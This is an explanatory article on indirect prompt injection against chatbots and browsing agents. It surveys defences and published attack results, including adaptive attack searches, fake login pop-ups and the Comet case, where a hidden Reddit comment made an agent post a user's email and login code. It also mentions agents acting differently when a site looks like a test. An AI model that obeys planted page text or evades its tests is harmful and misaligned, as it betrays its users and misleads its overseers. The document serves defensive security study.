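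Spotlighting may not work for the reason its designers intended. Google inserted a marker every eight characters into emails that its Gemini model read, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases. The model may fail to recognise a command in pieces, without learning that the text is data. That would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models rely more on how a text sounds than on how it is labelled. It would also make the defence weaker in some languages, as Google's researchers expect.

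Adaptive attacks did much better. When Nasr and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, a known attack succeeded in 28 percent of cases and their own search succeeded in 99 percent. Without spotlighting, the rates were 30 and 100 percent. The search typically needed about 14 attempts. However, the spotlighting they describe matches delimiting, the version Hines and colleagues advise against because an attacker who learns the markers can forge them. The result therefore doesn't show how well datamarking or encoding would have worked.

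Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness, but in their tests on GPT-5 Mini, spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75 to 47 percent. Results varied a lot between runs, so some of this drop could be chance, but it is a large drop to dismiss. Repeating the user's request after the page, or prompt sandwiching, lowered the success rate only to 69 percent.

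### Training the model to rank its sources

A developer can add spotlighting to somebody else's model, but only someone who can train the model can change how it treats different sources. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training OpenAI's models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and both above tool results, including web pages. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits the higher-ranked ones. A recipe assistant should therefore use metric units when the user asks, but shouldn't become a gardening assistant when told to.

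For web pages, they made the rule stricter, so that the model should ignore every instruction in browsing results. They took examples of a model searching the web and answering a question, then trained a second model to add instructions to the search results, rewarding it when the first model was misled. They then trained the first model to give its original answer even when the results contained the added instructions. On the soup page, the right answer would be the same short summary with or without the white line about rhyming.

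Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and reported that its robustness to jailbreaks improved by over 30 percent, even though they had deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training. This is encouraging for preventing offensive language, because an injected request for a slur is also a jailbreak attempt. However, the trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests. OpenAI's Model Spec follows the same principle by ranking text from a page below all instructions.

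A newer version of the training gives better results. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on conflicts between sources, generating new attacks during training. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Unsafe behaviour in general safety tests fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, while the model became more helpful. These tests cover much more than insults, and OpenAI was testing its own method, but the results suggest that a model can learn to rank sources without refusing everything.

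Guo and colleagues also report that the trained model got a perfect score on an internal test of injections against agents. That test was static, so the score is weak evidence of security. In the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, GPT-5 Mini with no added defence never fell for the known attack, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases.

The application also has to label each source correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained this way will give more influence to text with a privileged label. The mock application that Greshake and colleagues attacked in 2023 passed fetched text to the model as system messages. With a model trained to rank its sources, that mistake would make a stranger's instructions more powerful.

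### How the open versions held up

*StruQ* (2024) and *SecAlign* (2024) describe training methods for open models, which outsiders can examine more closely than OpenAI's. Both reserve special tokens to separate the instruction from the data, and a filter deletes those tokens from the page so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. StruQ trains the model on examples where the data contains an injected instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that follows the trusted instruction over one that follows the injected instruction.

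Handwritten attacks almost never worked against StruQ or SecAlign. In StruQ's own tests, the success rate of an automated attack that rewrites its wording fell from 97 to 9 percent on one model and from 100 to 36 percent on another. The GCG search, which optimises a string of tokens, still succeeded about 60 percent of the time. SecAlign appeared to stop GCG as well, with success rates near zero.

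Pandya and colleagues then designed a search for strings that focus the model's attention on the injected text. The attack succeeded against SecAlign in 75 percent of cases on a Mistral model and 57 percent on Llama 3, and in up to 80 percent with longer strings. They had the models' parameters and knew the whole prompt, so a commenter on a recipe site couldn't simply repeat the attack. But their result shows that GCG had failed because it was a poor search, not because SecAlign had removed the weakness.

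*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found that an existing handwritten attack still works to some extent against both defences. It also found that both defences made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims. This loss was easy to miss because the defended models still won about half the time in a common test that compares pairs of answers.

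An attacker may not need the parameters either. In tests of Meta SecAlign, a later version with 70 billion parameters, 5 percent of known attacks succeeded, compared with 96 percent of those that Nasr and colleagues found by watching how the system responded. They also broke StruQ in every case they tested, often with text that imitated a system message. This closely resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, because the filter removed the special tokens but not the official-sounding style.

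Source ranking is still the most promising of these defences against an instruction to offend. It determines whose requests the model follows, so it applies equally to requests for emails, rhymes and insults. It could also prevent mild rudeness, which an output filter might reasonably let through. But it can't stop the assistant from repeating a commenter's insult, because the user asked it to report what the comments say.

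### Detecting and removing injected instructions

Injected instructions are hard to detect on a recipe page because a recipe consists largely of instructions. A detector has to distinguish instructions meant for the cook, such as "simmer for twenty minutes", from those meant for the assistant, such as a line about rhyming.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?*, built two test sets of 900 questions with accompanying documents. They inserted instructions at the beginning, middle or end of each document that promoted links, products or political messages, and disguised these instructions in several ways.

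Existing classifiers did poorly. Llama Guard, which looks for harmful content, caught at most 39 percent of the altered documents in any condition, and usually under 10 percent. Protect AI's detector missed nearly every instruction that lacked a stock phrase about ignoring earlier ones. Meta's Prompt Guard caught between 40 and almost 100 percent, depending on the attack and its position.

Chen and colleagues trained their own detectors and did much better. One of them, based on a small language model called DeBERTa, caught 99 percent of the altered documents on average, even though it had seen only undisguised instructions in training. False alarms on clean documents were a problem, especially when the documents differed from those used in training.

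| Detector | Training documents | False alarms on SQuAD | False alarms on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | SQuAD | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| DeBERTa | TriviaQA | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | SQuAD | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | TriviaQA | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | SQuAD | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | TriviaQA | 6.1% | 0.1% |

SQuAD consists of tidy encyclopedia paragraphs, while TriviaQA includes text scraped from websites, with leftover menu items and, in one example, a hotel's invitation to book a room. A browsing assistant mostly reads messy text like this, so a detector trained on tidy paragraphs would be a bad choice. DeBERTa did well on both datasets when trained on TriviaQA, which suggests that better training examples could solve much of this problem.

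After detecting an injected instruction, the software can remove it and keep the rest of the document. Chen and colleagues first tried having the detector check each sentence and drop any it flagged. They also trained a model to find the injected passage and cut it out. Checking each sentence worked better overall, although the second method was good at removing instructions from the end of a document.

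Injections were most effective at the end of the text. Without a defence, an undisguised instruction changed the answer of a small Llama 3 model in 4 percent of cases when placed at the beginning and 47 percent when placed at the end. An instruction in the last comment on a page may therefore be more effective than one near the top, unless the software cuts it off. Sentence-by-sentence removal reduced the 47 percent to 3 percent. It worked less well against text that imitates a finished answer and then gives a new task, reducing that attack's success rate from 76 to 14 percent. The models' accuracy on the original questions hardly changed.

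None of those attacks adapted to the detectors. Nasr and colleagues put several detectors in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro and measured how often attacks got through and how many ordinary tasks the assistant could still complete.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a known attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
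| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

The detector PIGuard resisted attacks best but stopped the assistant from doing nearly half of its ordinary work. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a detector couldn't flag them without also flagging real notes. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having against careless attackers, because detectors are easy to install.

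MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the assistant makes the same tool call both times, MELON raises an alarm, since the page must have caused the call. This is a good way to catch an attack that steals a file, but it would miss an insult in a summary, because writing a summary doesn't require a tool call.

The other detectors don't depend on the assistant taking an action, so they could catch an instruction to offend. But the training examples in this experiment and the instructions in AgentDojo look nothing like a polite request for a ruder tone, and a detector might mistake such a request for ordinary writing. A commenter's insult with no instruction should get past an injection detector, since the detector is designed to find instructions.

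### Eight affected pages in a million

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if injected instructions are rare enough. About 8 pages per million in Common Crawl contained one. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of affected pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. In a million pages it would find

$$8 \times 0.90 = 7.2$$

affected pages, and wrongly flag

$$999{,}992 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000$$

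clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right would be

$$\frac{7.2}{7.2 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.07\%$$

or about one in 1,400. In a test with equal numbers of clean and affected pages, the same detector would be right about 99 percent of the time when it raised an alarm. Nothing about the detector has changed between the two cases.

The false alarm rates that Chen and colleagues measured are still too high. At 0.22 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about 2,200 pages in a million, and at 12.4 percent, about 124,000. For even half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about seven pages per million.

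A set of 900 clean documents is far too small to establish a false alarm rate of seven per million. A detector that raises no false alarms on those 900 could still have a true rate as high as 0.33 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Confirming the lower rate would take more than 400,000 clean pages without a false alarm.

Most injected instructions also fail without any detector. The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed 3.9 percent of them when reading plain text. The eight affected pages would therefore change about 0.3 answers, and the detector would prevent about 0.28 of those:

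$$8 \times 0.039 \times 0.90 \approx 0.28$$

That comes to roughly 36,000 false alarms for every altered answer prevented. That many might be acceptable for an assistant that can send money, but it's hard to justify for one that can do nothing worse than write a silly summary.

If the true rate were ten times higher than 8 per million, the detector would find 72 affected pages and still raise about 10,000 false alarms. But on a site where someone has posted instructions under half the recipes, most alarms will be correct.

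The software's response to an alarm matters as much as the error rate. If it refuses the whole page, one clean page in a hundred becomes unavailable. If it shows a warning each time, users will soon learn to ignore them. Removing only the flagged sentence does less damage, but it could delete a necessary instruction, such as soaking the beans overnight in a recipe. The software could also send flagged pages to a larger model for a second check. If that model wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, about 100 false alarms would remain, or more if the two models tended to make the same mistakes.

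### Limiting what a page can influence

The defences described so far all try to stop the model from being fooled. Another approach assumes that the model will sometimes be fooled and restricts what it can do in that case.

In CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, the assistant's actions are planned from the user's request before any untrusted text arrives. If a user asks for a summary of the soup page, the plan might be to fetch the page, summarise it and show the result. A line hidden in the page can't add a step that sends an email. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their tests because most of their attacks were guaranteed to fail. They don't consider these designs a general solution, though, because planning in advance suits only some tasks and makes an assistant noticeably less useful.

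Web browsing is a poor fit for it. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Prismata*, explain that a tool for sending email has a clear meaning, but a click on a web page might buy a bow tie, post a comment or reset a password. The assistant has to read the page to find out which, and the page may contain the attacker's text. Their defence, Prismata, gets around this by showing its labelling models only small parts of the page at a time:

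1. A model that sees only the user's task decides which kinds of content the task needs: text from the site's own developers, its users, outside sellers or advertisers.
2. For each button, link or form field, another model decides whether the task requires it. It sees only that element and the chain of containers around it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.
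3. A further check follows the same chain from the outside in and looks for signs, such as a "Reviews" heading, that strangers' text is about to begin. It then restricts everything below that point without reading it.
4. Ordinary code enforces the labels. It removes content the task doesn't need, makes other strangers' text read-only and blocks any click that the labels forbid.

An element gets the lower of the two levels of permission that steps 2 and 3 assign:

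$$\text{cap}(e) = \min(\text{cap}_{\text{gate}}(e),\ \text{cap}_{\text{biba}}(e))$$

where $e$ is the element, "gate" refers to step 2, and "Biba" to step 3, which takes its name from a security model of 1977. An attacker has to defeat both checks to gain access to a button.

Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on real pages to see how often that might be possible. Only 1,086 contained anything an agent could click or fill in, and all but 94 of those came after a warning sign such as a heading. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. Excluding those links left 15 risky cases. Language models did the labelling, so the counts may not be exact.

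They then tested Prismata with an agent based on GPT-5.4 Mini on copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, using three types of malicious pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking on it. On average, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from 85.5 to 0.7 percent and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 4.5 to 23.0 percent.

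When there was no attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task success rate from 29.9 to 26.6 percent, so the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks. It also raised the cost of running the models on a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

Prismata has had little testing against adaptive attacks, and nobody who wanted it to fail took part in the tests described here. Villa and colleagues ran three adaptive attacks on 20 tasks each. The attacks succeeded 65 to 100 percent of the time without the defence and never with it. For a single attack, zero successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 percent. Villa and colleagues also used an outside benchmark, WASP, but its plain attacks had worked only once in 42 attempts on the undefended agent, so there was little for Prismata to prevent.

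### Controlling actions and controlling words

CaMeL and Prismata mainly control an assistant's actions rather than the words it writes. Under CaMeL, a page can't change a plan to fetch it, summarise it and show the summary, but a model still has to read the page to write the summary. The assistant could follow the plan exactly and still insult the user in the summary. Prismata leaves text readable when the task needs it, so if a user asks what people thought of the soup, the assistant will read all the comments, including hostile ones.

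Removing unnecessary content is more useful, because none of the other defences above deals with copied insults. If the user wants only the recipe, Prismata's first step could remove the comments, along with any instructions or insults in them. Villa and colleagues didn't test summaries, so this is an inference from the design.

Prismata would also leave most known injected instructions in place. It protects people on honest sites against text from strangers, but it trusts the site's own text, and site operators wrote about four fifths of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. If the owner of the recipe site had added the white line, Prismata would leave it in place.

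The table compares the defences by how they work. The injection tests above counted keywords, links, messages and clicks, not abuse, except that Guo and colleagues used a broad measure of unsafe behaviour.

| Defence | Instruction to steal or act | Instruction to offend | Offensive words copied from the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Some help, mainly against known attacks | Some help | No help |
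| Source ranking | Helps, but adaptive attacks can defeat it | Helps, even with mild rudeness | No help |
| Detection and removal | Helps, with many false alarms | Helps if the detector recognises the instruction | No help |
| Limits on actions | Strongest protection | Little help | Little help |
| Removing content the task doesn't need | Helps against strangers' text | Helps against strangers' text | Helps, unless the user asked about it |
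| Output filter for offensive language | No help | Helps with blatant language | Helps, but may block quotations |

For an assistant that only summarises pages, source ranking and an output filter matter more than limits on actions. Source ranking can stop a request for mild rudeness that the filter would allow, and the filter can stop a slur when ranking fails. An assistant that posts comments or sends messages also needs limits on actions, which can stop it from publishing an insult it has already written.

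How much the adaptive results matter depends on the attacker. A prankster who leaves an instruction under a recipe usually won't see the answers it produces and has little reason to try 800 versions, so the static results may be a fair guide to their chances. Someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot is much more like the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, because they can edit their own page, ask the chatbot to read it and try again as often as the service allows.

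Source ranking does little against that second person, who is the user and can tell the assistant to do whatever the page says. The page's instructions then have the user's authority. The remaining defences are the model's refusals and the output filter. Nasr and colleagues also tested two defences against typed jailbreaks, one that adds an optimised safety prompt and one that trains the model to resist. Their attacks succeeded in 96 to 100 percent of cases, although the benchmark consisted mostly of dangerous requests rather than insults.

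## What still gets through, and how serious do makers consider it?

The newest assistants resist nearly all the injected instructions in their makers' tests, including those written by automated attackers, but researchers outside those companies still get web agents to reveal passwords. Almost all of this work measures how often a page can take control of an assistant for theft, sabotage or unauthorised payments, so it doesn't show how often a page can make an assistant abusive.

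### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The model's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes two tests of indirect prompt injection.

OpenAI ran one of them itself, using an automated attacker called GPT-Red to plant malicious instructions in third-party content. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the attacks. The earlier figure was 96.23 percent, presumably for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Failures fell from about one attempt in 27 to one in 476. OpenAI doesn't say whether the safeguards it adds in production were on.

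OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra's training had prepared it for this kind of test. For its tests of typed jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. It doesn't describe doing the same for injections, so the 99.79 percent may overstate Astra's resistance to them.

The security firm Gray Swan ran the other test, using 1,810 attacks selected from its arenas earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and operating a computer. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks predated Astra's release and came from a fixed collection, so they probably weren't adapted to it. An attacker who could revise the text after seeing how Astra responded might succeed more often.

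OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models resist almost everything in them. One used connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as email. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, that was the only injection test OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it used known attacks. The score looked reassuring at the time, but by September the test was too easy to be worth reporting.

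### Claude

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later the same month. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0 percent succeeded within 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), called it "our least prompt injectable model yet".

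"Solved" is still too strong. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers try, a result of zero would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

They aren't a random sample either, since somebody at Anthropic had to choose them.

Results for earlier Claude models show how much depends on the safeguards and on the attacker's patience.

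| Model and setting | Attempts | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | Adaptive attacker, 100 per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, and the others from VentureBeat's accounts of the system cards. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 seems to have done much worse in a browser than the older Opus 4.5, but it may have faced a harder test. Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.5 rate as a share of all attacks the model encountered, whereas in a per-scenario rate, one successful attempt makes the whole scenario a failure.

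A model that resists instructions in a web page may still comply with a malicious user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of any model compared. That weakness matters little to a user with a harmless request, such as a soup recipe, but it could matter a lot when the user has written the hostile page to get an offensive answer.

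None of these is Anthropic's latest model, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two more in November.

### Google's layers

Google has explained its defences in some detail, but VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents found no published injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan pages and emails before they reach the part of Gemini that plans its actions. Further checks look for signs of injection as the model reads. Google accepts that no detector catches every attempt, so fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Another system checks proposed actions and should ask the user to confirm the riskiest ones.

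The address rules are sensible protection against data theft, because an attacker has to send the stolen data somewhere. They don't stop an insult, which only has to appear in the answer the user is already reading. To block insults, Google depends on the classifiers and the model, which it expects to fail occasionally.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* explains how the company tests the agent in its Chrome browser on thousands of imitation websites. When the agent requests a real address, software intercepts the request and returns the imitation. Google does this partly because an agent may behave differently if a site looks like a test, so an obviously fake address could make the agent seem safer than it is. The design is careful, but an outsider can't judge Chrome's resistance to prompt injection from a description of the test site.

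### Why nobody can rank these rates

Opus 5's 2.0 percent and Astra's 8.5 percent may not be directly comparable. Both figures come from Gray Swan, with 15 attempts allowed, but the two companies may have used different attacks, settings and safeguards. The choice of attacks alone could affect the results, because a collection of successful attacks may leave out those that earlier Claude or OpenAI models defeated.

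Rates with different numbers of attempts are even harder to compare. If each attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after a hundred, but the actual rates were 33.6 and 63 percent. Evidently they aren't independent, and attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios while almost all fail in others. Nobody can therefore calculate a persistent attacker's exact success rate from the rate for one attempt.

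The formula can still show a difference between tests. At Astra's internal failure rate of 0.21 percent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed at most about 3.1 percent of the time, and less if the failures cluster in a few scenarios. Gray Swan's estimate was 8.5 percent, which requires an average success rate of at least 0.6 percent per attempt. So Gray Swan's attacks or settings were probably at least about three times as hard for Astra as OpenAI's own.

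The tests also differ in what counts as a successful attack. An attack can succeed by making a browser agent click a button or a coding agent run a command. A chatbot that summarises a page can't do either, but it can write an offensive sentence, and none of these tests measures that.

### An attacker that watches the agent work

Researchers outside the companies have tried to find attacks that fixed collections miss. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built a system that designs injections for a particular agent and task:

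1. It lets the agent do an ordinary task and records what the agent reads, clicks and sends to its language model.
2. It ranks the parts of the pages that attracted the agent's attention and that an attacker could alter.
3. It puts a placeholder in the most promising spot, runs the agent again and uses the agent's recorded reasoning to write an injected instruction.
4. It runs the whole task with the instruction in place, and another model judges whether the agent adopted the attacker's aim and achieved it.
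5. If the attack failed, it studies the record and tries another wording or another spot.

The agents worked in a closed imitation of the web with connected email, shops and social networks. The system found 44 attacks on four web applications, using three language models and two agent designs. In three of the attacks, an instruction in one application led the agent to do harm in another.

The count of 44 discoveries can't show how likely any attempt was to work without the number of failures. A longer search might also have found more. The researchers ran the agents in their own sandbox rather than in a finished commercial browser with its maker's safeguards on.

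The attacker needs to watch the traffic between agent and model only while preparing the attack, and can do so using a copy of the agent on their own computer. After that, an ordinary user account is enough, because the instruction can go into a comment or a profile. Syros and colleagues looked for leaks, harmful actions and blocked tasks. An agent that posted an insult from the user's account would presumably count as a harmful action, but one that insulted the user in a summary wouldn't fit any of the three categories very well.

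### A login box that no task needs

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker who knows much less, with no information about the user's task, the agent's design or the model behind it.

The attacker copies a genuine web page and adds a pop-up with a message that login is required to continue. An automated process writes the text to suit the page. If the agent clicks, it reaches a fake login page whose description also matches the original site. The attack succeeds when the agent enters private information there.

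The paper describes an agent's next action as

$$a_t=\Pi(s_t,T,B,H_t)$$

where $s_t$ is what the agent currently sees, $T$ the user's task, $B$ the background information from the user, $H_t$ the history so far, and $\Pi$ the agent's way of choosing. The attacker changes only $s_t$. If the agent now decides to log in when it would otherwise have carried on with the task, the altered page caused the change.

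Averaged over test tasks, the attack succeeded from start to finish 86 percent of the time across different language models and 79 percent across different agent designs. The attacker didn't adapt the text to each agent. These rates are presumably for agents without added protection, but Guo and colleagues report that the attack remained effective against the defences they tried.

LoginTrap's setup helps explain the gap between 86 percent and the fractions of a percent in OpenAI's test. The attacker controls the entire page, and the user or agent has already arrived at the copy. The request to log in is also believable, because many real sites require a login before showing anything useful. An agent that always refused would therefore be a poor assistant.

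An injected insult has no such cover, because summarizing a recipe never requires the assistant to insult the user. A model that checks instructions against what the user wants should recognize this one as out of place. (A page could try to make rudeness look relevant by posing as a comedy roast.) The 86 percent figure is therefore a bad estimate for injected insults, and probably much too high.

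### Browsers that carry data between sites

Since 1995 browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. For example, a recipe site can't see the balance on a bank site open beside it, but an agent can read both sites.

Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers in early 2026. In four of them, an injection on one page could get the agent to read data from other sites. In June, LayerX, the company behind the custom-font trick, got several AI browsers to leak credentials, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet (Mascellino, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, 2026).

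Neither result measures the risk to an ordinary user. A browser fails a test like this if a researcher finds one method that works, even if it resists many others. LayerX also sells browser protection, so it has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. Still, a thief needs only one working method to steal from a bank customer.

### A weakness that may never go away

OpenAI doesn't claim that training will end the problem. In December 2025 it described using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to strengthen its Atlas browser. The attacker could try an instruction in a simulation, see how the browser agent reasoned and acted, and revise the instruction. In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive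 instead.

OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks it had found. But it compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering, and thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve it completely. The Decoder fairly contrasts this admission with the Opus 5 results, but those results don't refute OpenAI, because a model that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a new one.

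The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view the same month. It warned against treating prompt injection as a new form of SQL injection, since the fix for databases has no equivalent in current language models. It thought prompt injection might never be fully preventable, so it advised developers to assume that a model can be confused and to restrict what a confused model can do. For example, a model shouldn't have access to powerful tools while it reads strangers' emails. The centre also recommended monitoring for suspicious behaviour.

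OpenAI advised users to stay logged out of accounts that a task doesn't require, to check the agent's proposed actions before confirming them, and to give it narrow tasks instead of permission to do whatever is needed.

This advice helps prevent theft but does little to prevent insults. A logged-out assistant can't leak the user's bank balance, but it can still produce offensive language, and the user can't approve or reject a sentence before reading it. A narrow request may help a little, since an assistant looking only for a recipe's cooking time has less reason to read the comments.

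### The same comment with two different endings

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated an injection attack on Comet. It hid instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag. A user then asked Comet to summarise the page.

Although the user had only asked for a summary, Comet followed the instructions. It looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code and read it in the user's Gmail. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

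If the hidden text had asked for an insult instead, the attack would still have begun with a stranger's comment and an innocent request, and it would have exploited the same weakness. But the user would have seen the insult immediately and could have closed the page, and the attacker would have gained nothing.

Comet could do serious damage only because it could open a logged-in email account and post on Reddit. An assistant without such access can do little worse than insult or mislead the user.

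### What the companies test and pay for

The companies' priorities show in their tests. Gray Swan's test of Astra covers data theft, destruction of data, system compromise and unauthorised payments. OpenAI also tested Astra in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and counted seven kinds of bad outcome, including unauthorised transactions, leaks and unauthorised messages to outsiders. With its usual rules about asking for confirmation, Astra sent unauthorised messages in 1.4 percent of cases, compared with 8.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An unauthorised email to a customer would count whether it was insulting or polite.

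OpenAI tests for hateful output in a different part of the same report, with requests that combine text and images. The user makes the requests in those tests, which don't use web pages. The injection tests don't check for slurs, so neither set of tests shows whether instructions on a web page can make the chatbot produce one.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, take a similar approach. When OpenAI opened its programme in 2023, it excluded getting the model to say bad things, unless the problem also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify. When Google opened its bounty for AI products in October 2025, it covered attacks that leak data or make a product take unwanted actions, and directed complaints about content to the products' feedback tools. Both companies therefore treated an injected insult as a content problem.

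Under Microsoft's severity scale for AI systems, a prompt injection counts as a vulnerability if it has a specific security impact, which would be hard to show for an insult alone. In 2024, Anthropic expanded its model safety bounty to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning ones that work on many different questions, in areas such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. An insult on a recipe page would not have been a dangerous enough jailbreak to qualify.

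Companies revise these terms often, so anyone with a case should check the current ones. A researcher could also improve their chances by showing that the instruction that produced the insult can make the assistant do something else, such as open a private page.

### The case for a low ranking

An insult usually does little harm. The user can see it, ignore it and ask again, whereas someone whose login code has been stolen may not find out until they've lost the account. Companies have limited staff to investigate reports, so it makes sense to deal with stolen accounts first.

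A bounty for insults would also be hard to run. Companies would have to decide whether each answer was offensive enough to pay for, and many people would send screenshots of chatbots they had provoked themselves. Companies often couldn't reproduce the answer, because a model may respond differently to the same page an hour later. Content reports at least go to people who know the rules on offensive language.

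An output filter may still stop a blatant insult, but it won't stop an agent from quietly copying a password into a form.

### The case against

The low ranking is justified only if the user is an adult who is reading alone and can shrug the insult off, but some users are children. OpenAI trains Astra to behave differently with users under 18 and tests it in six areas: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, dangerous or age-restricted activities, gore and self-harm. The list doesn't include verbal abuse. A twelve-year-old who asks about a homework page and gets a string of insults may well think the chatbot meant what it said.

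When a shop's public-facing assistant reads customer reviews and answers questions on the shop's site, one hostile review could affect everyone who asks about that product. If the bot posts its answers on social media, trolls can also enjoy results they would normally never see.

The victim may also be someone other than the user. A person with a grudge could put instructions on a web page telling assistants to describe a former colleague in abusive terms. Anyone who asked about her, including a prospective employer, might then get the abuse presented as a neutral summary. She couldn't report the answer because she wouldn't see it. Greshake and colleagues considered this kind of defamation plausible in 2023, and it seems much more serious than an ordinary rude remark.

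Security teams have their own reason to care as well. If an assistant insults a user because a comment on a web page told it to, another attacker may be able to use the same method to get a login code. The insult is only limited evidence of that risk, because a model may agree to a rude joke and still refuse to send a password, and an assistant without tools has no way to send one. But for an agent with access to somebody's email, an injected insult is a warning that does little harm itself, and it would be a mistake to treat it as just another complaint about offensive language.
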